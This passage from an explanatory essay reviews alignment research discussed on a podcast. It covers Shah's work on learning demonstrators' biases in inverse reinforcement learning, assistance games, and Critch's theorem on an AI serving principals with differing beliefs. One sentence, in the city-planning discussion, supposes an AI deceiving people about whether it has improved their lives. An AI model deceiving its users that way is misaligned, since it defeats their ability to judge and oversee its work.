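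The averages for all twelve demonstrators come from the paper. The other two columns average the paper's separate figures for the demonstrators without noise and those with noise.

| How the planner models the demonstrator | Without noise | With noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural, assumed optimal | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Neural, assumed Boltzmann-rational | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
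| Neural, learned with known rewards (Algorithm 1) | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Neural, learned without known rewards (Algorithm 2) | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Algorithm 2 without the optimal starting point | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Exact value iteration | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

On average, both learning algorithms did better than either fixed assumption. But when the demonstrator wasn't noisy, learning the biases did no better than assuming there were none. Much of the advantage comes from not having to know in advance whether the demonstrator is noisy.

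Shah had expected known rewards to help far more than they did. Algorithm 1's lead comes entirely from the two noisy hyperbolic discounters, on which it scores over 98% and Algorithm 2 scores about 76%. On the other ten demonstrators, Algorithm 2 scores slightly higher, with 88.4% to Algorithm 1's 87.7%.

The 2.6% score illustrates the impossibility proof. Without the optimal starting point, Algorithm 2 predicted behaviour better than the full version. When the team moved the walls and kept the rewards, it predicted 72% of the optimal agent's actions, against 64%. Yet the rewards it inferred were useless. The score is also exactly 2.6% for all twelve demonstrators, which suggests that the inferred rewards hardly depended on which demonstrator the algorithm learned from. If so, the network had learned something close to the planner in the proof, which ignores the reward function.

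### Was the benefit "dwarfed"?

According to the paper's abstract, the benefit of learning the planner is "dwarfed" by the loss from replacing an exact planner with a neural one. The evidence comes from one demonstrator, the optimal agent. Exact value iteration scores 98.1% on it, compared with 86.9% for Algorithm 1 and 86.2% for Algorithm 2 in the paper's text. The 86.2% figure seems to be a mistake. It matches the paper's full results for a variant that adjusts the planner and rewards in turn, whereas Algorithm 2 as defined in the paper trains them jointly and scores 88.5%.

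So the loss is about 10 or 11 percentage points in the case that suits the exact planner best. The average gain from learning is 7 to 10 points over assuming Boltzmann rationality and 19 to 22 over assuming optimality, so "dwarfed" is too strong. The exact planner averages 71.9% over all twelve demonstrators, well below both learning algorithms, because it fails badly with noise, scoring 8.7% on the noisy version of the optimal agent. Its results follow the same pattern as those of the neural planner that assumes optimality, so it was evidently modelling an optimal agent throughout.

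The claim is better supported for demonstrators without noise, where the exact planner beats both learning algorithms by about 9 points even though it ignores the biases. Shah told Filan that anyone willing to assume Boltzmann rationality could do without the neural planner and "would do better". That is plausible, but the paper has no results for an exact planner that allows for noise, which would be the natural comparison.

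### Filan's objections

Filan found it odd to express "close to optimal" through the planner's starting weights. How far the planner drifts from them depends on the length of training and the size of its steps, so these settings act as a crude prior that nobody chose deliberately. He would have penalized moving the weights away from those of an optimal planner. Shah said he had tried the first approach he thought of, and agreed that a penalty would probably be better and easier to control.

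Filan also objected that the paper places biases in planning, whereas many of the biases psychologists describe are false beliefs about the world. Shah's simulated people receive an accurate world model and then plan badly with it. Shah replied that a planner could begin by distorting the true model. Filan doubted that a typical biased person has an exact model of the world somewhere in the brain, and Shah accepted that. He added that the slipping probabilities were the same in every grid, so the network could learn only one fixed distortion of them. That would not describe a person who misjudges each new situation differently.

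A third challenge was that the long list of human biases might favor the Boltzmann model, since that model assumes so little about how people go wrong. By 2020 Shah mostly agreed. A useful model has to give every action a reasonable probability and better actions a higher one, and the Boltzmann model does both. He still expected it to need more data than a correct model of the biases, and to get systematic mistakes wrong.

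### A city or a better life

Filan first asked what the paper was for, and Shah gave a reason he no longer believed. He had once thought that a superintelligent system would look like an expected utility maximiser, an agent that scores possible outcomes and picks the action with the best average score. On that view, the only open question was which scores to give it, and the obvious plan was to learn them from people. By the interview, Shah was fairly confident that learning a reward function from behaviour alone and optimising it perfectly would not work. He was "not at all convinced" that the paper would matter for aligning very capable AI.

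He still thought that AI systems would have to infer what people want, and compared them to very capable personal assistants who are unsure of their employer's preferences and ask. Filan would rather have a superintelligent system that does a defined task, such as planning a city, than one that generally improves his life. He argued that the narrower goal must be easier, since a system that can help with everything can also help with cities, and that it's easier to check whether a city exists and is any good.

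Shah agreed that planning a city takes less capability, but didn't think it was any safer. In his view, most of the safety comes from the system trying to help, which it can do at any level of competence, starting with scheduling meetings. He also thought people could judge whether an assistant had improved their lives, as employers already do. An AI might deceive them about that, but the same risk exists with planning a city. Filan replied that employers can judge assistants because they give them specific tasks. Shah offered his Alignment Newsletter as a counterexample. He had once remarked that it could use a nicer design, and two colleagues produced one, checking with him along the way.

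Shah and Filan disagreed less than they seemed to. Shah's city-planning AI would read books, study earlier planners, survey future residents and bring its plans back for approval. Filan remarked that little of this resembled inverse reinforcement learning and guessed that watching people do the task might be a fifth of the process. Shah said he had imagined much less than that.

Shah's formal model of helpfulness was the assistance game. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who developed the idea with Russell and others, explained it to Filan in a later episode. In its simplest form, called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a human and a robot act in the same MDP and receive the same reward, $r(s, a_H, a_R; \theta)$, where $a_H$ and $a_R$ are their actions. Only the human knows $\theta$, which specifies what is worth having, so the robot has to learn it from what the human does.

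A robot that naively applies ordinary IRL to someone's morning routine would wash its own face and try to drink coffee. In an assistance game, it would make the coffee while the person washes. Ordinary IRL also assumes that people behave as if nobody were watching, whereas in an assistance game the human can act in order to teach the robot. Shah told Filan that the game rewards a robot for asking when it's unsure, and for waiting to ask until the answer matters. He said that if researchers succeeded in building agents like this, there would no longer be any existential risk.

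Hadfield-Menell was more cautious, calling assistance games mainly an analytical tool. He told Filan that building current systems this way would not meaningfully reduce existential risk, because they can't yet track uncertainty about goals well enough. Assistance games also don't remove the problem in Shah's paper, because the robot still has to interpret the actions of a human whose behaviour, as Hadfield-Menell pointed out, is limited by biology and upbringing. If its model of the human is wrong, it can still learn the wrong $\theta$.

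Shah did move to DeepMind. The podcast TalkRL introduces him as a research scientist there and lists assistance among the topics of its interview with him.

### How wrong can the model be?

Later researchers have mostly asked how much harm it does to model the human wrongly. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated many biases by altering parts of the value iteration formula. They found that treating a systematically biased person as noisy could be worse than making no inference. But a robot that models the bias correctly can learn more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one. In their driving example, a rational driver does the same thing whatever speed they prefer, while a short-sighted one who likes speed pulls out to overtake. Assuming the right type of bias but the wrong strength still worked better than assuming noise. This supports the conclusion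 of Shah's paper that AI systems will need some built-in knowledge of human biases.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found both bad and good news. With continuous actions, a tiny error in the human model can produce a huge error in the inferred reward, if someone places it at exactly the actions in the data. Under a smoothness condition called strong log-concavity, however,

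$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\, \mathbb{E}_s\left[ \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi^* \,\Vert\, \tilde\pi\right) \right]$$

Here $\theta^*$ and $\tilde\theta$ are the true and inferred reward parameters, $\pi^*$ and $\tilde\pi$ are the person's real and assumed policies, KL measures how far apart the two policies are, and $c$ is a constant from the smoothness condition. A more accurate model of the person therefore guarantees a tighter limit on the error.

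Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say Shah's paper pioneered learning human models from data, but they are less hopeful about models that are wrong. They object that two reward functions can have similar parameters and still favour very different behaviour, and that nobody has shown when the smoothness condition holds. Using a stricter measure, they prove that even a mild error about the person's discount factor or the transition probabilities can cause very large errors in the reward. Shah's simulated people had errors of this kind, but the errors did little harm when there was no noise, probably because finding the best square was nearly enough for a good score.

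Filan's point about beliefs has also become a research topic. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how far behaviour leaves an agent's reward and whole world model undetermined, and what this means for predicting the agent in new conditions. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) consider a case where the observer lacks information the agent had. For example, a doctor's decision can look irrational because the records omit what the doctor saw. Their method looks for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the decisions optimal.

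People may also still be finding out what they like, as when someone tries several kinds of film before settling on thrillers. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell, 2026) shows that what an observer can recover depends on how the person learns. If the observer knows only that the person's average loss from bad choices shrinks to zero, the observer can find the best action but has no guarantee of learning how much better it is than the rest. If the person's choices settle into the Boltzmann pattern with a known $\beta$, the observer can estimate the rewards, up to a constant, from how often the person picks each action. This known kind of noise helps because someone who always picks the best option never shows how close the second-best came.

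*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) still uses the Boltzmann model to learn from human demonstrations, but gives $\beta$ separate values for a person's first demonstrations and for those the robot requests later, because people pay attention to different things in each.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) instead drops the model of human behaviour and expresses something like Shah's assumption 2a as a number. For each demonstrator $k$, someone declares a limit $\epsilon_k$ on how far that demonstrator falls short of the best possible total reward. The method keeps every reward function consistent with all the limits, so each new demonstrator can only narrow the set. With enough variety among the demonstrators, it can recover the rewards that make the best policy optimal, even if no demonstrator comes close to that policy.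 A constant reward always fits the limits, because every demonstrator is optimal under it, so the method needs another rule to exclude it. If a declared limit is too small, the method can also exclude the true reward, and behaviour alone can't reveal the error.

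## Andrew Critch on one AI system serving people who disagree

Shah's algorithms learned from one person. Andrew Critch assumed that a machine could already find out what any one person wants, and asked what it should do for two parties who disagree, such as a couple who share a household robot or two countries deciding whether to build a powerful AI system together. Critch calls each party a principal, meaning a person or institution on whose behalf the system acts. The principals have different goals and different beliefs about the world, and they have to agree on a policy before the system starts running. If they can't agree, each may build its own system.

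Critch has a doctorate in algebraic geometry and had worked as an algorithmic trader and at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI safety. MIRI announced his theorem in January 2017 (*New paper*, 2017). *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) gives the proof and a long list of limitations, and *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) states the result more clearly. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) adds a small experiment, and is the paper Filan chose for the episode.

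### Harsanyi's theorem and a bet over cake

For groups whose members differ only in their goals, economists have had a standard answer since Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Suppose that every member of a group maximises expected utility, and that the group as a whole does so too. Suppose also that whenever all the members prefer one option, so does the group. Then the group's utility function has to be a weighted sum of the members' own:

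$$U = w_1 U_1 + w_2 U_2$$

The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ never change, so the principals only have to bargain over their size. Critch told Filan that many ways of combining preferences that once felt different to him turned out to be weighted sums. But the theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the probability of each outcome, a premise that Critch said often goes unstated.

In an example from Critch's papers, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, Bob is 90% sure it will be green, and neither cares about the colour. If the robot splits the cake equally, each gets half. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it's red and to Bob when it's green, each expects 0.9 of a cake. Both prefer the second plan, although one of them will get nothing.

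No fixed weights produce this plan. In Critch's version, a whole cake is worth 30 to either person and half a cake is worth 20, so each of them expects 27 from the bet, compared with 20 from an equal split. Let $r$ be Alice's share of the total weight. Giving Alice the whole cake scores $30r$, giving it to Bob scores $30(1-r)$, and splitting it scores 20. So whatever the colour, the robot gives the cake to Alice if $r$ is above two thirds, gives it to Bob if $r$ is below one third, and splits it if $r$ is between the two. At exactly one third or two thirds, it could use the colour to break the tie, but one of them would still expect no more than 20.

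### The theorem

Let $h_i$ stand for everything the machine has observed and done by step $i$. Critch proved that a policy $\pi$ is Pareto optimal exactly when, for some starting weights $w_1, w_2 \geq 0$ that add up to 1, it satisfies this condition at every step:

$$\pi(h_i) \in \arg\max_{\alpha} \Big( w_1\, P_1(o_{\le i} \mid a_{<i})\, E_1[U_1 \mid h_i, \alpha] + w_2\, P_2(o_{\le i} \mid a_{<i})\, E_2[U_2 \mid h_i, \alpha] \Big)$$

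Here $\alpha$ is a choice of probabilities for the next action, and $P_j(o_{\le i} \mid a_{<i})$ is the probability that principal $j$ gave to the observations so far, given the machine's past actions. $E_j$ is the average under principal $j$'s beliefs if the machine follows the policy afterwards. So the machine judges each principal's interests by that principal's own beliefs, and multiplies each principal's weight by how well they predicted what it has seen.

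"Pareto optimal" here means that no other policy is strictly better for both principals. *Servant of Many Masters* uses the stricter and more familiar definition, that nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Under that definition the theorem needs a small correction, because if Bob's starting weight is zero, the formula allows the robot to ignore changes that would help Bob without hurting Alice.

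If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake turns out to be red, their weights become 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Alice now has 90% of the total, which is over two thirds, so she gets the cake. If each had been only 60% sure, Alice would have 60% and the robot would split the cake. Both would prefer a split in that case, since the bet would be worth only 18 to each of them.

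Over many events, the weights can move much further apart. Suppose two principals start with equal weights, and one assigns a probability of 0.8 to each event that occurs while the other assigns 0.4. Each event doubles the ratio between their weights, so it reaches 32 to 1 after five events and 1,024 to 1 after ten. The better predictor gains control over both the machine's goals and its predictions. If both principals always assign the same probabilities, the ratio never changes and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's.

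### How the proof works

Critch told Filan that the theorem is "just linear algebra" and that the only special thing about it was bothering to think about it. Each policy can be plotted as a point on a graph, with Alice's expected utility on one axis and Bob's on the other, each calculated from that person's own beliefs. The machine can choose randomly between two policies at the start and stick with the choice. By varying the odds, it can reach any point on the line between them. The available points therefore form a shape without dents, and every point on its outer edge has the highest weighted sum for some pair of weights. Without randomisation, a good compromise could lie in a dent, where it would not have the highest weighted sum for any pair of weights.

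The next step is to imagine a coin that lands on Alice's side with probability $w_1$. If it does, the world works the way Alice believes and the machine's reward is her utility. Otherwise, the world works the way Bob believes and the reward is his utility. A policy's average reward in this imaginary world equals the weighted sum, so a Pareto optimal policy is the best policy for a single decision problem.

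The machine never sees the coin, but its observations are evidence about how the coin landed. Following Bayes' rule, the machine multiplies the probability of each side by how likely its observations would be if the coin had landed on that side, which gives the changing weights in the theorem. The machine behaves as if it were finding out whose goals are correct, although the coin is only a device for the proof. Critch suggests in his 2017 draft that some people's sense of discovering moral truths by observing the world could come from a similar process.

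### A robot on a frozen lake

Desai and his co-authors tested the idea in FrozenLake, a simple grid game. One principal wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed every move works. The other wanted goal 2 and believed each move fails with probability 0.2, sending the agent to an unintended neighbouring square.

In a world where moves always worked, the agent first headed for goal 2, but after eight successful moves it turned and went to goal 1. The second principal had assigned a joint probability of 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, to those eight successes, so the first principal's relative weight had grown about sixfold. In a slippery world, the agent's first move failed. The first principal had considered this impossible, so that principal's weight immediately fell to zero and stayed there.

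The team also used 100 simulated runs from each position to estimate how much reward the second principal, who lost, still expected at each stage. That principal stayed optimistic until the agent turned, and then expected much less. People who discover that they have lost may want to back out. Critch and Russell say that their approach could help negotiations succeed "provided the principals remained willing to uphold the contract", but the theorem gives the principals no reason to do so.

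The experiment illustrates the formula but doesn't test whether anyone would accept such a deal. It also isn't really reinforcement learning, as one of the NeurIPS reviewers (2018) pointed out, because the program is given both models in advance and calculates the policy from them.

### Why Critch doesn't recommend his own formula

Critch wants people to share control of powerful AI because he thinks sharing is fair and because people who share something don't have to fight over it. He worries about countries fighting over AI as they might over oil, and about companies wasting attention on wars over technical standards. His papers add that countries racing to build rival systems would have less time to make them safe.

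Each side in a negotiation has a fallback, called its BATNA, or best alternative to a negotiated agreement. Critch's alternative to the podcast, for example, was a day of writing. A side may reject a plan that falls just short of its fallback, even though the plan could have been improved for that side without making the other side worse off. Critch treats the fallbacks as unknown, so making a plan Pareto optimal, with no such improvements left, makes an agreement more likely. It doesn't guarantee one, because a policy that serves only Alice is also Pareto optimal.

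But he told Filan that he doesn't take the theorem as a guide to what people should do. Suppose, he said, that he assumes Zencastr, the service they were using to record, protects his privacy, and Filan knows that it doesn't. Critch agrees to the interview and later discovers that the company has violated his privacy. He has in effect lost a bet, and his false belief made him willing to cooperate. An AI system following the formula would settle a bet like this at every step, and a principal with poor beliefs could lose almost all influence. Critch considers this unfair, but he had no theorem for the right balance between fairness and getting everyone to agree.

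A second NeurIPS reviewer called the paper "conceptually genius" but raised the related objection that people often prefer a fair deal to a Pareto optimal one that favours the other side. Economists had already questioned whether such a bet is an improvement. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No‐Betting‐Pareto Dominance*, argue that tastes can't be wrong but beliefs can, so a trade that depends on incompatible beliefs is less clearly desirable than one that depends on different tastes. They would count a change as an improvement only if a single set of beliefs could make it attractive to everyone. The cake bet fails this test because Alice gains from it only if the chance of red is above two thirds, and Bob only if it is below one third.

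Filan asked how the work could make the world worse. Critch answered that someone might simply run the formula. People would sign up because the plan looked excellent given their own beliefs, and those whose beliefs were wrong would get "really screwed over". He thought this unlikely, because few people would use any one idea. He hoped instead that researchers would design ways for the principals to share information, so that they start on a more equal footing.

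The formula also gives people a reason to lie about their beliefs, though a third reviewer thought that principals would want to supply accurate models because the machine rewards good predictions. Suppose Alice, who is still 90% sure of red, claims to think both colours equally likely. If the cake is red, her weight is 0.25 to Bob's 0.05 and she gets all of it. If it's green, her weight is 0.25 to Bob's 0.45, still enough for an equal split. She now expects 29 instead of 27 by her real beliefs, while Bob expects only 18 by his. Critch lists this kind of misreporting among the unsolved problems in his 2017 draft.

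### Is it irrational to disagree?

Filan began by objecting that the two principals perhaps shouldn't disagree in the first place. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same priors, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities are equal. A prior is what someone believes before seeing any evidence. Common knowledge means that both people know something, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Filan also cited Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, who argue in a passage quoted by Econlib that another person's opinion is a powerful summary of everything that person knows.

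Critch replied that Aumann's assumptions aren't close to true of real people. Genes and culture give people different priors, and many adults have barely talked to anyone from another culture. Filan found it harder to see why common knowledge was unrealistic, since he often has disputes in which both sides know they disagree. Critch doubted that both sides really know this. Two people arguing about privacy from AI systems might eventually make a concrete prediction that people without privacy will be distressed, then go home without checking whether they mean the same thing by "distressed". In his experience, if people who disagree keep talking, they always find a confusion or a difference in information that they had missed.

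The point about priors is enough to answer Aumann. The point about common knowledge also limits where Critch's own theorem applies, though Filan didn't raise this. Both 2017 papers assume that the principals have common knowledge of each other's beliefs, and Critch calls this assumption critical. If real people rarely have such knowledge, few real negotiations meet the theorem's conditions. The Zencastr example doesn't meet them. If it did, Critch would have known that Filan expected trouble and could have asked why. His 2017 draft suggests that Alice might give up some of her weight for Bob's information, but it offers no procedure for this.

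Filan also suggested that people can revise their priors by reasoning, as when someone learns a new rule of logic, so people from different cultures might still reach agreement by arguing. Critch agreed that this happens, but said that someone who does this becomes a different Bayesian agent. A perfect Bayesian would need infinite computation. Real people and computers change their beliefs by thinking, without new evidence, and Critch said his work didn't handle this well. The formula fixes each principal's probabilities at the start, so a principal who later thinks harder and spots a mistake keeps losing bets because of that mistake.

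### The stock market

Filan argued that people already live with institutions that reward knowledge. Stock traders with better information profit at the expense of others, yet the market is stable and probably leaves most people better off than their alternatives. Critch disputed that people are broadly happy with it, and pointed to Occupy Wall Street. He compared the claim to announcing that everyone is fine with meetings at six in the morning, when those who object stay silent because they think they're alone. He also asked what happens if 1% of people can afford the best predictions and use them to gain most of the resources. Filan said that people who know little can buy an index fund, which holds a share of the whole market. Critch replied that nobody becomes a billionaire that way. He had worked in finance and didn't want to abolish the stock market, but he thought it left out people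 without powerful institutions behind them.

The comparison is closer than either of them said. In *The Market Organism*, Blume and Easley (2006) model traders who have different fixed beliefs about random events and buy securities that pay out if a particular event happens. In their simplest case, each event multiplies the ratio of two traders' wealth by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it, the same arithmetic that produced 32 to 1. "The market is a Bayesian learner," they write. The trader whose beliefs are closest to the truth eventually owns almost everything, even if those beliefs are also wrong. In their model, a more patient trader can also outlast a better-informed one.

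The traders in this model can't learn, whereas real investors can learn from prices or stop betting. This may be part of why markets seem more tolerable than the model implies. Critch's principals are more like the model's traders, because they agree to all the bets before the machine starts. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) describes circumstances in which restricting financial trades would benefit people with different beliefs.

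Filan asked why nobody had proved the theorem before 2017. Critch guessed that people who study sequential decisions and people who study beliefs hadn't combined their work. But Blume and Easley had done something very similar at least a decade earlier. In their formula for a Pareto optimal division of goods, each trader's weight is multiplied by the probability that the trader gave to past events. Critch's result is broader because it applies to any machine acting for several people, but its central idea wasn't new. Desai and colleagues don't cite the economists.

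### Social choice for AI since 2020

Critch told Filan that individuals from various groups had taken an interest in the work, but no lab as a whole had, and there had not been many follow-up papers. He hoped to bring people together around "machine implementable social choice". Social choice theory is about how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Filan asked whether it had ever helped people cooperate, and Critch was doubtful. In his account, the RAND Corporation commissioned Aumann, Thomas Schelling and others during the Cold War to devise ways for nuclear powers to disarm, and they admitted they had failed, but he wanted researchers to try again.

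Social choice for AI is now an active field, mostly for reasons other than his theorem. Developers commonly train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, survey research on what happens when those people disagree. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the standard method ranks answers by how often a random person prefers each one to a random alternative, which gives the same ranking as an eighteenth-century voting rule called the Borda count. This favours answers that most people find acceptable over ones that some love and others hate. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules under which nobody gains by misreporting their preferences. It uses real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers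 and trolley problems to illustrate what people lose under different rules.

This research addresses part of Critch's list of unsolved problems, but mainly concerns conflicting preferences. The Borda count gives a person whose choice comes from a false belief the same weight as anyone else. That avoids the unfairness Critch described, but it does not separate what people want from what they are mistaken about.

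His theorem seems to have had little direct follow-up. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites Critch and Russell in a footnote for the point that Harsanyi's theorem needs common beliefs, and argues against treating alignment as the aggregation of preferences at all. Economists have studied differing beliefs for much longer. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) continues a line of research that includes a 1979 impossibility result by Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser on combining a group's beliefs and its values separately.
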